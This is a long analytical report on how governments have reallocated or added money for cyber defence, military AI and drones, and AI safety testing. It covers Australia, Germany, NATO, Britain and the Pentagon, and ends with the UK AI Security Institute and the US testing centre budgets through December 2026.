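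The budget papers showed that most of the money for REDSPICE was already in the defence budget. According to iTnews' *Defence cancels SkyGuardian drones to fund REDSPICE cyber plan*, the programme would receive A$4.2 billion over its first four years, of which A$588.7 million, or 14 percent, was new. The rest would come from Defence's long-term investment programme, but the papers did not identify which projects would lose funding.

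Penny Wong, an opposition senator, asked about this at a committee hearing three days after the budget. Matt Yannopoulos, the Defence Department's associate secretary, said the government had cancelled SkyGuardian, a A$1.3 billion plan to buy at least twelve armed surveillance drones for the Air Force. Other money came from Signals Directorate projects whose work REDSPICE had "subsumed", as Startup Daily reported.

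The sources of the first four years' money were therefore roughly these:

| Source | A$ billion |
|---|---|
| New money | 0.6 |
| SkyGuardian | up to 1.3 |
| Other defence projects, including the directorate's own | at least 2.3 |
| Total | 4.2 |

The drone money was a genuine reallocation from a named programme, but the figure is an upper limit because some of the money might have fallen due after the four years. The directorate's absorbed projects were at least partly relabelling. The remainder is hard to classify without a list of projects. Overt Defense's *Australia Slashes Landmark Defense Projects, Including SkyGuardian, to Pay for Cyber Investment* (2022) reported that the Army's plan for new infantry fighting vehicles had also lost money to REDSPICE. The next government cut that order from 450 vehicles to 129, but in 2023 and as part of a different review that gave priority to missiles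 and landing craft.

SkyGuardian was an easy project to cancel. Australia had spent only about A$10 million on it, no Air Force unit depended on the aircraft, and an American company was going to build them. By contrast, officials told the same hearing that cancelling an order for French submarines could cost up to A$5.5 billion, the Newcastle Herald reported. The Signals Directorate belongs to the defence portfolio, so the same minister was responsible for the cancelled project and the agency that benefited.

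The cancellation still hurt some companies. The manufacturer, General Atomics, had spent an estimated $30 million of its own on the Australian bid (Breaking Defense's *Aussies secretly cancel $1.3B AUD drone deal*, 2022), and local firms had hoped for work as suppliers. Sadler's *‘A classic mess’ ASPI says, as govt scraps Defence drones* reported the verdict of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence research organisation. The Labor opposition complained that the government had "secretly cancelled" the drones, and the Defence Department replied that it had recommended the change itself (Defence Connect's *Defence rejects criticism over SkyGuardian scrapping*).

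The secrecy probably helped the government. If it had announced the cancellation first, the manufacturer and its Australian partners could have lobbied against it before the budget. But it also meant that Parliament and the public heard about a A$9.9 billion increase on Tuesday and learned only on Friday what the Air Force had given up for it. Labor won the election that May, kept REDSPICE and did not bring back the drones.

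### Germany borrows outside its limit

Germany loosened its limit on borrowing to pay for computer security without cutting other budgets. Since 2009 its constitution has limited federal borrowing, adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), a rule known as the debt brake. The main parties agreed to loosen it in March 2025, after Donald Trump's return to office had made them doubt American protection.

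The first proposal exempted only defence. Changing the constitution takes a two-thirds majority, so the other parties needed the votes of the Greens, who insisted on a broader definition of security. The final text also exempts the protection of computer systems, the intelligence services, federal civil protection and aid to countries under unlawful attack. The outgoing parliament passed the amendment a month after the election, because parties likely to oppose it had won more than a third of the seats in the new one.

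The government's combined spending on these purposes counts towards the borrowing limit only up to 1 percent of GDP, which was about €43 billion in 2025. The regular defence budget alone was about €62 billion, so any additional spending on computer security was exempt. A minister who wants €100 million to protect hospital networks no longer has to cut another programme, although parliament still has to approve the money.

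The exemption also gives the government an incentive to relabel existing spending. If the interior ministry was already spending €100 million a year on secure servers, that money counted towards the borrowing limit before the amendment. Now the government can class the servers as exempt and spend €100 million more on pensions or roads without breaking the limit. Security spending stays the same, but the exempt total rises by €100 million. To find out whether the amendment has improved protection, one would have to compare individual programmes before and after it.

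Interest on the new debt does count towards the ordinary limit, so it will leave less for other spending. The finance ministry's 2025 plan showed federal interest payments roughly doubling by 2029. Germany could afford to start this way because its public debt was low for a large economy. France and Italy, with much higher debts, would find it harder to do the same.

The list does not mention AI. Protecting government systems from AI-assisted attacks would fit under computer security, but research into whether an AI model is dangerous in other ways might not.

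### NATO's 1.5 percent

Three months later, at a summit in The Hague, NATO's members agreed to raise their defence and security spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. Trump had demanded that figure, but few European governments could have reached it with military spending alone. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, proposed splitting it. At least 3.5 percent would go to the armed forces under NATO's existing definition of defence spending. Up to 1.5 percent could go to protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, and supporting innovation and the defence industry.

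Critics immediately said that governments would count existing spending toward the second category. The wording supports this criticism, because members promised to "allocate" the 3.5 percent but only to "account for" the 1.5 percent, which a government can do without spending more. The list of purposes is also so broad that a railway, a power line or a university laboratory might qualify.

Britain's own figures are strong evidence for the charge. The government said that June that it expected to reach 4.1 percent of GDP in 2027, with 2.6 percent for defence and 1.5 percent for the rest, which would meet the second target in full eight years early. For Britain, 1.5 percent of GDP is about £45 billion a year. The government had published its spending plans two weeks before the summit and announced nothing close to that amount in new protection, so it must have already planned most of the spending.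 The whole national cyber programme of 2016 to 2021 would have made up about 3 percent of one year's target.

In the best-known example, some Italian politicians suggested counting a €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily as defence spending, on the grounds that troops might need to cross it. After the American ambassador to NATO objected to counting bridges with no military value, the Italian government said it did not plan to use defence money for the project.

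Still, the category has some advantages. Keeping the two targets separate stops governments from using civilian projects to meet the military one. Some of the civilian spending also matters militarily, since tanks cannot reach Poland over bridges too weak to carry them. And the target gives officials who want money for hospital backups or network security an argument they have usually lacked when dealing with finance ministries. The argument is weak in Britain, which has already met the target and so does not need to spend more to satisfy its allies. It may work better in countries that are still well below 1.5 percent by their own count.

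NATO could reduce the relabelling by asking each member to list what it spent on these purposes in 2024, and judging progress by the increase since then. Members are due to review the targets in 2029.

### Cutting aid to pay for defence

Britain funded part of its increase in military spending with money from another department. Prime Minister Keir Starmer told the Commons on 25 February 2025, two days before he met Trump in Washington, that defence spending would rise to 2.5 percent of GDP by 2027 and that the government would cut foreign aid from 0.5 percent of national income to 0.3 percent to pay for it. The cut was worth about £6 billion a year, more than the total Britain had announced for its three cyber programmes over fourteen years.

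The government described the defence increase as £13.4 billion a year, but the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research organisation, put the real increase at about £6 billion, close to the saving from aid. The government also said that defence would reach 2.6 percent if it counted the intelligence agencies, but it already funded them, so the extra tenth of a percentage point came from relabelling existing spending.

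Aid was easier to cut than most budgets. The people who benefit from it live abroad and cannot vote in Britain, and polls that week found that more Britons supported the exchange than opposed it. Starmer's party had promised not to raise the main taxes, and its borrowing rules left little room for more debt. Cutting £6 billion from hospitals or pensions would have hurt millions of voters. Few British towns depend on aid contracts the way Lima, Ohio, depends on building tanks.

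The law was not much of an obstacle either. A 2015 act sets a target of 0.7 percent of national income for aid, but a minister who misses it only has to explain why to Parliament. Boris Johnson's government cut aid to 0.5 percent in 2021, citing the cost of the pandemic. Some of its own MPs rebelled, but the Commons voted 333 to 298 to accept the conditions for returning to 0.7 percent, so by 2025 ministers knew that they could cut aid and stay in office.

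Anneliese Dodds, the development minister, resigned over the decision. She supported higher defence spending but thought the government should also have considered taxes and borrowing. She warned that Britain could not keep its promises to Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine on such a small budget, particularly as the government was spending much of it on housing asylum seekers in Britain.

There is also a security argument against the cut. In his 2010 review, Cameron had doubled aid to fragile countries because, he said, "the costs are always far higher" when a government fails to prevent a conflict and has to send troops. On that view, Starmer moved money from one kind of protection to another. In July 2025 the government confirmed that it was ending the Fleming Fund, a £265 million aid programme that helped poorer countries track drug-resistant infections. These infections spread across borders, and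 the laboratories that look for them can also give early warning of other outbreaks.

It is uncertain how much of the money went to new threats. Most of it went into the general defence budget, which pays for soldiers, submarines and ammunition, though the government said at least a tenth of equipment spending would go to newer technologies such as drones and AI.

Starmer said he wanted to restore aid when the public finances allowed. Johnson's government had said the same in 2021, and aid had not returned to 0.7 percent by the time Starmer cut it again.

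## Military AI and drones in the Pentagon budget, 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon began its first well-known AI project in 2017, eight years before Britain promised to put at least a tenth of its equipment spending into newer technologies such as drones and AI. The Pentagon's early programmes cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and it started them largely with money it already had. For 2027 it requested $54.6 billion for a single drone office, far more than it could find by trimming other programmes.

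### Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up a team to apply machine learning to video from surveillance drones. The drones were producing more footage of the war against Islamic State than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software that would find objects in it and alert someone. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the team, known as Project Maven, began with six people. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), Work did not mention a sum of money, but he told the team to absorb existing AI projects in defence intelligence, so part of Maven was existing work under a new name.

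An online encyclopaedia entry, *Project Maven*, puts the project's initial funding at $70 million, but *Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA* (Cassano, 2018) gives a figure of $16 million in the defence policy act for fiscal 2018. If both are right, the Pentagon found most of the early money elsewhere in its budget, but it is unclear which programmes it came from.

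Congress authorised the full $93.1 million the Pentagon had requested for Maven for 2019, although Google employees had resigned over their company's part in the project. By then Maven had moved from a general budget line for quick prototypes to another line, where it was the largest item. Its funding reached $221 million in 2020, according to Defense Daily. The House wanted to cut $50 million from the $250 million request for 2021, but House and Senate negotiators authorised the full amount. The Pentagon planned to halve Maven's budget by 2023, presumably because the armed services would by then be paying for the software themselves.

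### The Joint AI Center

In June 2018, the Pentagon asked to reprogram $75 million to establish the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was meant to spread AI across the armed services. Doubleday (2018), in *DOD wants $75 million to establish Joint AI Center*, reported that $70 million of this would go into the defence-wide research account. The request was part of an 85-page package of budget changes, the Department of Defense's *June 2018 Prior Approval Request (Omnibus)* (2018). The Pentagon usually pools the savings in such a package, which makes it hard to tell which programmes' savings funded a particular new one.

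Because the centre was a new programme, the Pentagon needed the congressional committees' consent whatever the sum. Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors government spending, complained that starting programmes this way avoids proper oversight by Congress. The complaint was reasonable, because a handful of legislators were deciding whether to start a programme that the Pentagon expected to cost $1.7 billion over six years, over 20 times the sum they were asked to approve.

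The centre went ahead, and Congress mostly asked for information in return. The defence policy act of August 2018 authorised $10 million for an independent commission on AI and national security, whose job included studying risks and ethical questions. The act also added $15 million for Army and Air Force AI research that the Pentagon had not requested. A year later Congress required a report on the centre every six months. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre into a larger office for data and AI.

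### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones and other uncrewed vehicles within two years. China had more ships, missiles and troops, and Hicks hoped that large numbers of expendable machines would partly offset this advantage. She said the Pentagon would not ask for new money in fiscal 2024. The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that the Pentagon sent Congress a classified reprogramming request in January 2024, which suggested that it meant to cut other programmes.

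The Pentagon got about $500 million for Replicator for 2024, but official accounts of its source differ. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) lists a $300 million reprogramming request and $200 million in new appropriations. In U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024), the Pentagon attributed about $300 million to the appropriations act and the rest to existing authorities. The act apparently supplied some of the money that the Pentagon had first hoped to reprogram, in which case less of Replicator's funding was reallocated than Hicks had planned. Because the reprogramming request was classified, outsiders cannot tell which programmes lost the remainder. Some observers feared it would come from missiles also meant for the Indo-Pacific.

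Legislators complained that they could not find out what they were buying, and asked for briefings. DefenseScoop reported that the 2024 appropriations agreement required information on companies that had demonstrated such systems, including any that had moved from small-business research grants to regular Pentagon programmes. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, warned a House committee in October 2023 that the Pentagon's normal buying rules were too slow for Replicator's timetable. A former defence official said that by the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of machines instead of thousands.

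In August 2025, a new counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, took over Replicator's second phase. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) became the main successor to the first phase.

### The order to move 8 percent

In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the new defence secretary, told the armed services and defence agencies to find cuts worth 8 percent of their planned spending. Robert Salesses, the acting deputy secretary, explained that the Pentagon would take about $50 billion from the Biden administration's plan for fiscal 2026 and spend it on President Trump's priorities, although some early press reports described this as a cut to the overall defence budget. If carried out in full, the reallocation would have been one of the largest in the Pentagon's history.

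Hegseth protected 17 categories of spending, including operations on the Mexican border, nuclear weapons, missile defence of the United States, submarines, munitions, cyber security, attack drones and defences against small drones. The list covered support for the military command in the Pacific but not for the commands in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Eight percent of the entire 2026 plan would have been about $70 billion, so the $50 billion target suggests that more than a quarter of the budget was exempt.

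Budget analysts expected the Army to lose the most, because much of its money pays for soldiers, vehicles and bases that were not on the list. They also noted that new administrations often order such reviews and that Congress could restore whatever it wanted. The Army did make cuts that May, cancelling the M10 Booker, a light tank, and saying it would stop buying Humvees and Gray Eagle surveillance drones. Its leaders talked of redirecting about $48 billion over five years, mainly to other Army programmes. The Booker's cancellation has lasted, and Congressional Research Service tables for 2027 show no money for it in the request or in any committee's bill.

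It is much harder to say whether $50 billion moved, because the Pentagon does not appear to have published an account that matches the cuts with the programmes that gained. The administration soon found an easier way to pay for its priorities. Roll Call's *Hegseth gets bipartisan pushback for defense spending strategy* (2025) reported that the administration's 2026 Pentagon request relied on $113.3 billion from reconciliation, more than twice what the 8 percent order was supposed to free.

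### A request for $54.6 billion

DAWG had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested about 240 times as much, and more than a hundred times what Replicator had in 2024. It asked for only $1 billion of this through the regular appropriations bill:

| DAWG funding | $ million |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 225.9 |
| 2027 request, regular appropriation | 1,000 |
| 2027 request, reconciliation | 53,600 |
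| House Appropriations Committee's bill, June 2026 | 1,000 |
| Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, November 2026 | 3,000 in added money |

The Pentagon requested another $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", all of it from reconciliation. Together these were the largest parts of roughly $103 billion for new technology in the $350 billion reconciliation request, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington.)

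Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, gave three reasons for using reconciliation: the Pentagon would have more freedom over when to commit the money, many of the increases were meant to happen only once, and the technology was changing quickly. Breaking Defense's *Here's what's at risk if the Pentagon's $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026) reported that he named DAWG as an example of the fast-changing technology. The White House budget office had a more political reason, which was that Republicans would not have to give Democrats a matching increase for domestic programmes if they could pass the defence increase alone.

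Hurst's argument about technology has some merit, because drone designs can become outdated within months, while an ordinary budget request describes purchases a year or more before the money arrives. But the argument does not explain why the amount was so large. A small office would have had to commit $54.6 billion soon after its predecessor, which had a budget of around $500 million a year, had missed a target.

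### What senators objected to

Republicans led much of the opposition. In April, Ken Calvert, who chaired the House subcommittee on defence appropriations, told Air Force leaders to put their priorities in the regular budget or in a supplemental. At a hearing in June, Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the administration was "taking a terrible risk". Mitch McConnell, who chaired its defence subcommittee, replied that it was "safe to conclude" there would be no such bill, Exchange Monitor (2026) reported. They were discussing the F-35 fighter, and the regular request included only $10 million for one of its upgrades.

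In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected most strongly to using one-time money for recurring costs. A manufacturer will not build a second factory for drones or missiles because of one year of high funding. The administration had put $43.4 billion for multiyear missile contracts in the one-time request, which the committee called "at best, a contradiction in terms".

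Stopgap laws make the problem worse because they continue regular appropriations but not reconciliation money. If DAWG received $53.6 billion in one year and the next year began with a stopgap, DAWG could keep spending what was left, but it would get no new money for the programmes started with that sum unless Congress wrote an exception.

The committee also complained that the Pentagon had been slow with its 2025 reconciliation money, committing only half of it in almost a year. The pace then picked up. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of Breaking Defense's reporting, said the Pentagon had committed $142 billion by the start of fiscal 2027, about nine-tenths of what Congress had provided. The Pentagon was hurrying because any uncommitted money would face an automatic cut of 8.3 percent. Rushing can lead to poor contracts, but it shows that the Pentagon can commit such sums when it has a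 deadline.

Oversight was also difficult. CSIS found that about 70 percent of the reconciliation request would go to defence-wide accounts, which the Secretary's office manages, and that public documents contained little about what the money would buy. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 policy bill would limit DAWG's money and Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier laws required.

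### How the committees responded

In June the House Appropriations Committee approved the $1 billion for DAWG in the regular request, which was all the Pentagon had asked it to fund. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill that nobody had written, so the committee had not made the deep cut implied by headlines about a $54.6 billion programme receiving $1 billion. In July the House passed a budget resolution, the first step towards reconciliation, with $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion. The Senate postponed a vote on its own version, which had the same amount.

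The Senate Appropriations Committee's November draft of its regular bill includes nearly $69 billion for some of the items the administration had left to reconciliation, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. DAWG would get an additional $3 billion. If the committee also kept the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG's total would be about $4 billion, or 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted and nearly 18 times its 2026 budget. The committee would divide the added money among the armed services, so the central office would control less of it.

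The draft comes closer to a reallocation than anything else in the 2027 budget debate. The committee added about $92 billion for its priorities, yet its total was $25 million below the regular request, so it must have taken about $92 billion from other parts of that request. Some of this only delays spending, because the committee would pay for several ships, including three submarines, in instalments. The largest addition was for missiles rather than drones, while DAWG and the counter-drone task force got $5 billion between them.

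The draft also reduced the administration's plans for Golden Dome, a US missile defence system. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported that the Republican-led committee thought reliance on reconciliation "threatens" the programme. The committee provided $9.4 billion in regular appropriations for work the administration had wanted to fund through reconciliation.

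### The position in December 2026

In April, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, hoped Congress would pass a reconciliation bill in November, after the elections (Breaking Defense, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers. On 23 November, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation. He expected a final defence total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). That would be less than either appropriations committee proposed, so even the Senate's $3 billion for DAWG is uncertain.

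Republicans lose their majorities in January and will then need Democratic votes to pass a reconciliation bill, so Congress is very unlikely to provide the $53.6 billion in the form the Pentagon requested. The June supplemental request, mainly for the Iran war, was another possible source of funding, with almost $12 billion for drones, satellites, computing and other priorities. But most Democrats oppose the request because the war is unpopular and the Pentagon had not yet used all of its 2025 money.

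Congress had finished none of its twelve annual spending bills by the end of November (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Under the stopgap funding law, DAWG can spend no faster than its 2026 rate unless Congress makes an exception. If Congress extends the law to 19 March 2027, as House appropriators have proposed, DAWG would get at most about $105 million in the first five and a half months of the fiscal year. The same restrictions were delaying more than 150 new military programmes in October.

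The White House has asked Congress for exceptions in stopgap funding for 22 Pentagon programmes. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) lists $5 billion for Golden Dome, more than $21 billion for submarines, and authority to spend on missiles and defences against drones. More requests were to follow.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is still planning for a larger drone force. A 30 November memo set October 2027 as the target for opening an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would combine its drone efforts. *Cancellations, investigations, and even impeachment could be ahead under Democratic Congress* (Myers, 2026) had listed the command among projects that could collapse without funding.

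The Pentagon could still try to pay for drones by cutting other spending. Hurst said in the spring that the Pentagon would look for another strategy if reconciliation failed. In *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*, experts told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was probably preparing alternatives, and that these would force hard choices between cheap drones and advanced weapons.

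### Aircraft that Congress put back

The committees' treatment of older aircraft suggests how such a choice might go. The administration asked for no money for the Air Force's E-7A, a radar plane that watches for enemy aircraft, and almost none for Black Hawk helicopters. It also wanted fewer Chinooks. The Congressional Research Service's figures, in billions of dollars, show what three committees did next:

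| Aircraft | Request | House Armed Services | Senate Armed Services | House Appropriations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-7A radar plane | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Chinook helicopter | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Black Hawk helicopter | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Gray Eagle drone | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

House appropriators added $2.6 billion for the first three, more than two and a half times what they gave DAWG. Senate appropriators later added $360 million for Chinooks in their own draft. The Gray Eagle is also a drone, but a large, remotely piloted one that the Army had decided to stop buying in 2025. The extra Gray Eagles would go to the Army National Guard, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). The Guard has units in every state, so every member of Congress has a possible interest in its equipment.

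Local interests are only part of the explanation. Insinna (2026) reported in *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* that the House committee restored the E-7A after Pentagon leaders signalled that they meant to continue it. Congress had already continued the programme in 2026, when the administration first tried to cancel it. The committees also do not reverse every cut, since the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted the helicopter cuts in full.

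These cuts would not have paid for DAWG either. The Pentagon had about $1.5 billion for new Black Hawks and Chinooks in its 2026 budget and requested roughly $1.1 billion less for 2027. Adding the roughly $1.5 billion that the committees wanted for the E-7A brings the savings to about $2.6 billion, less than 5 percent of the $54.6 billion requested for DAWG. The administration was asking for a very large amount of new money and making some unrelated cuts. To find $54.6 billion within its budget, the Pentagon would have had to give up something like the F-35, the new B-21 bomber and most of its submarine purchases for the year.

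### How much pays for testing and protection

Public documents, including the Congressional Research Service's tables, do not show how much of the AI money would pay for testing. Most of the DAWG and AI Arsenal requests were in broad defence-wide lines, and a weapons programme normally pays for its own trials from its research budget. Even a small share for testing could have been a large sum, since one percent of DAWG's request would have been $546 million, more than twice the office's entire 2026 budget.

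The clearest evidence points to less independent testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees realistic trials of major weapons from 94 staff to 46, saying that it duplicated work elsewhere in the Pentagon and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is useful, because the service that wants to buy a weapon has a reason to judge its trials leniently. Independent testing matters more for a drone that selects its own targets, since it may fail in conditions its developers never thought to try.

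Defence against drones has done better. The House committee's bill provides $1.4 billion for Task Force 401, more than it gives DAWG, and the Senate draft adds $2 billion for the task force. Like air defence in the 1950s, this protection consists of military equipment that manufacturers and soldiers ask for. Only part of it protects against AI, however, because human pilots still steer many of the drones that the equipment would shoot down or jam. Jamming the radio link works against those drones but may not stop one that can find its target without a pilot.

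Little of the identifiable money addresses other dangers from AI, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or acts against its operators' instructions. The Pentagon has a direct reason to test for such behaviour in systems its own forces will use, but less reason to spend its budget testing commercial models before millions of civilians use them. The government has given that job mainly to a much smaller office in the Commerce Department.

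## Public money for AI safety and security testing, 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department's testing centre gets about $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although Britain's economy is only about an eighth the size of America's. Both offices test new AI models, often before release, to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Neither office can stop a company from releasing a model that fails their tests.

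### Britain's AI Security Institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce (a foundation model is a large AI system that developers can adapt to many uses). At first the taskforce was supposed to help Britain build and use these models as well as study their dangers. Safety soon became its main job, and that November Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The government promised to keep the institute's funding at the 2024-25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. Ministers did not name a programme they would cut to provide the £100 million, so it counts as new money.

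Labour kept the institute after winning the election of July 2024. Within weeks of the election, the new government shelved £1.3 billion of other computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the Conservatives had never set aside the money for them. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or free speech.

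The June 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million over four years. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, this was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which is mostly about economic growth. The £2 billion also had to cover a twentyfold expansion of public computing power for AI research and up to £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies.

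AISI's money comes from the research budget of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's plan, DSIT (2025), lists £66 million for AISI in 2025-26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. AISI's planned budget runs to 2029-30 because the Treasury counts research as investment.

Nothing was cut to pay for AISI. It receives about 0.4 percent of the department's research budget, which totals £58.5 billion from 2026-27 to 2029-30 and grows faster than inflation. But of the nine organisations and programmes in the plan, only AISI and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes have less money in 2029-30 than in 2025-26. The EU contribution falls partly because a temporary guarantee scheme is ending. Over the same period, funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs risky scientific projects, rises from £184 million to £400 million.

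According to a footnote in the plan, AISI's funding is meant "to maintain current operations". That will be difficult if prices rise. With inflation of 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029-30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025-26 prices, a sixth less than AISI's £66 million budget for 2025-26. That budget may include some one-off costs, but DSIT does not explain the difference.

The plan is easier to change than an American appropriation. The department describes its figures as a guide and intends to move money away from programmes that underspend or perform poorly. It could double AISI's budget by moving another 0.4 percent of its research money, without taking anything from another department. It could cut AISI's budget just as easily. Universities and laboratories that want the same money have been lobbying the department for much longer.

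### The American testing centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, before Congress had voted any money for it. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's official measurement standards. Congress first funded it in March 2024, allowing up to $10 million from NIST's laboratory budget, which the same law cut from about $890 million to $857.2 million.

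A central fund for modernising government technology added a one-time sum of about $10 million that July. Biden asked for close to $50 million for fiscal 2025, but Congress never passed a regular spending bill for that year, and the full-year stopgap kept the institute's funding roughly the same.

For 2026 Congress again provided "up to" $10 million for the centre, by then renamed, and required "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole, according to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. NIST could therefore give the centre much less than $10 million without breaking the instruction.

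The $55 million was a smaller increase than it seemed. Senator Murray's office described it as $20 million more than the year before, but NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows the agency's AI funding rising by only $5 million, from $51 million in 2025 to $56 million in 2026. The senator's office and the agency probably counted different projects as AI. If so, up to $15 million of the reported increase was existing funding relabelled as AI.

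### A request to take money from other laboratories

In April 2026 the Trump administration proposed raising the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The budget submission gives the new total as $27 million, apparently because the two documents treat an inflation adjustment differently. NIST's laboratory funding would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

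The submission shows which programmes would lose. The figures are in millions of dollars and leave out local projects that members of Congress add:

| NIST laboratory programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, including the testing centre | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Quantum technology | 62.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 | 38.0 |
| Measurement science and services | 388.8 | 332.0 | 284.7 |
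| Communications and cyber security | 135.2 | 135.2 | 128.1 |
| Other laboratory work | 179.1 | 173.3 | 143.3 |
| Total | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 |

This would be a true reallocation, because the money for AI testing would come from named programmes in the same account. But it would be small. The other programmes would lose $131.7 million in total, and the centre would gain $17 million, about an eighth of that. The administration wanted to spend less on NIST in any case, and most of the cuts would have nothing to do with AI.

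NIST expected to keep all its laboratory posts, so the cuts would fall on contracts, grants, supplies and equipment. Universities and small suppliers would be affected first. The programme for cyber security and privacy would lose about $3 million while attacks on computer networks were increasing.

A larger shift had already taken place in 2026, when measurement science lost $57 million while quantum technology gained $28 million, biotechnology $16 million and AI $5 million. According to NIST (2026), its managers had decided to protect work on critical technologies, communications, cyber security and measurement services, and to spread the cuts over everything else. The 2027 request would reverse the gains for quantum technology and biotechnology after one year.

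Of the centre's extra money, about $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The centre would add 34 posts, including two specialists in offensive hacking. It would publish eight evaluations in 2027 instead of four, and twelve in 2029 instead of five. The submission allows between $144,000 and $169,000 a year for each experienced researcher, while leading AI companies pay several times as much. A larger budget would solve only part of the hiring problem, because federal pay rules would still apply.

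At a hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said he wanted talented people to come to the centre for temporary "tours of duty". He added that testing models "does require resources", FedScoop reported. This support was unusual from an administration trying to cut most civilian science. The House Science Committee's briefing paper for the hearing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), described the centre's funding increase alongside a proposal to end a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers.

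### How much room the appropriators had

The House committee kept the $175 million for manufacturers. It gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration had asked for, and added $274.6 million for local research projects that individual members had requested. Gates and Szakal list no separate House figure for the testing centre.

The Senate committee proposed more money overall in the bill it published in November. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI among the fields the money should support. It also gives no amount for the centre. Congress specified the centre's share for 2026 in the statement accompanying the final law, and the 2027 figure will probably not be settled until the two houses agree on a new statement.

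Both committees had tight budgets. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* provides $77.3 billion, $670 million less than in 2026. That has to pay for the FBI, federal prosecutors, NASA, weather satellites and preparations for the 2030 census. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* refers to "limited resources" and notes that the census needs substantial extra money near the end of each decade. The Constitution requires the census, so appropriators cannot postpone it to fund something else.

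The centre's $17 million increase is only about 0.02 percent of the House bill. For 2026, Congress provided $663 million for local projects in NIST's research and construction accounts, 66 times the maximum it allowed for AI testing. Senator Patty Murray secured $10 million for computing and data infrastructure for AI research, as much as the centre's whole budget. She later toured the AI research centre at the University of Washington, which is in her state.

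The local projects may well be good, and a university can use AI computing for many years. But the subcommittees evidently have some room in their budgets, and they tend to use it for things a member has requested on behalf of particular people. The manufacturing programme has centres throughout the country, and their clients would notice if it closed. The testing centre has no comparable group of clients, and nobody can point to a disaster that one of its evaluations prevented.

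If Congress extends the stopgap to March, the centre will have about $4.7 million for the first five and a half months of the fiscal year. It cannot count on the money for the 34 new posts until Congress passes a regular appropriations bill.

### What an authorisation would change

No statute establishes the testing centre. The Commerce Department set it up under its general powers, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 without a vote in Congress. A later secretary could close it in much the same way, though the appropriations committees expect notice of a reorganisation.

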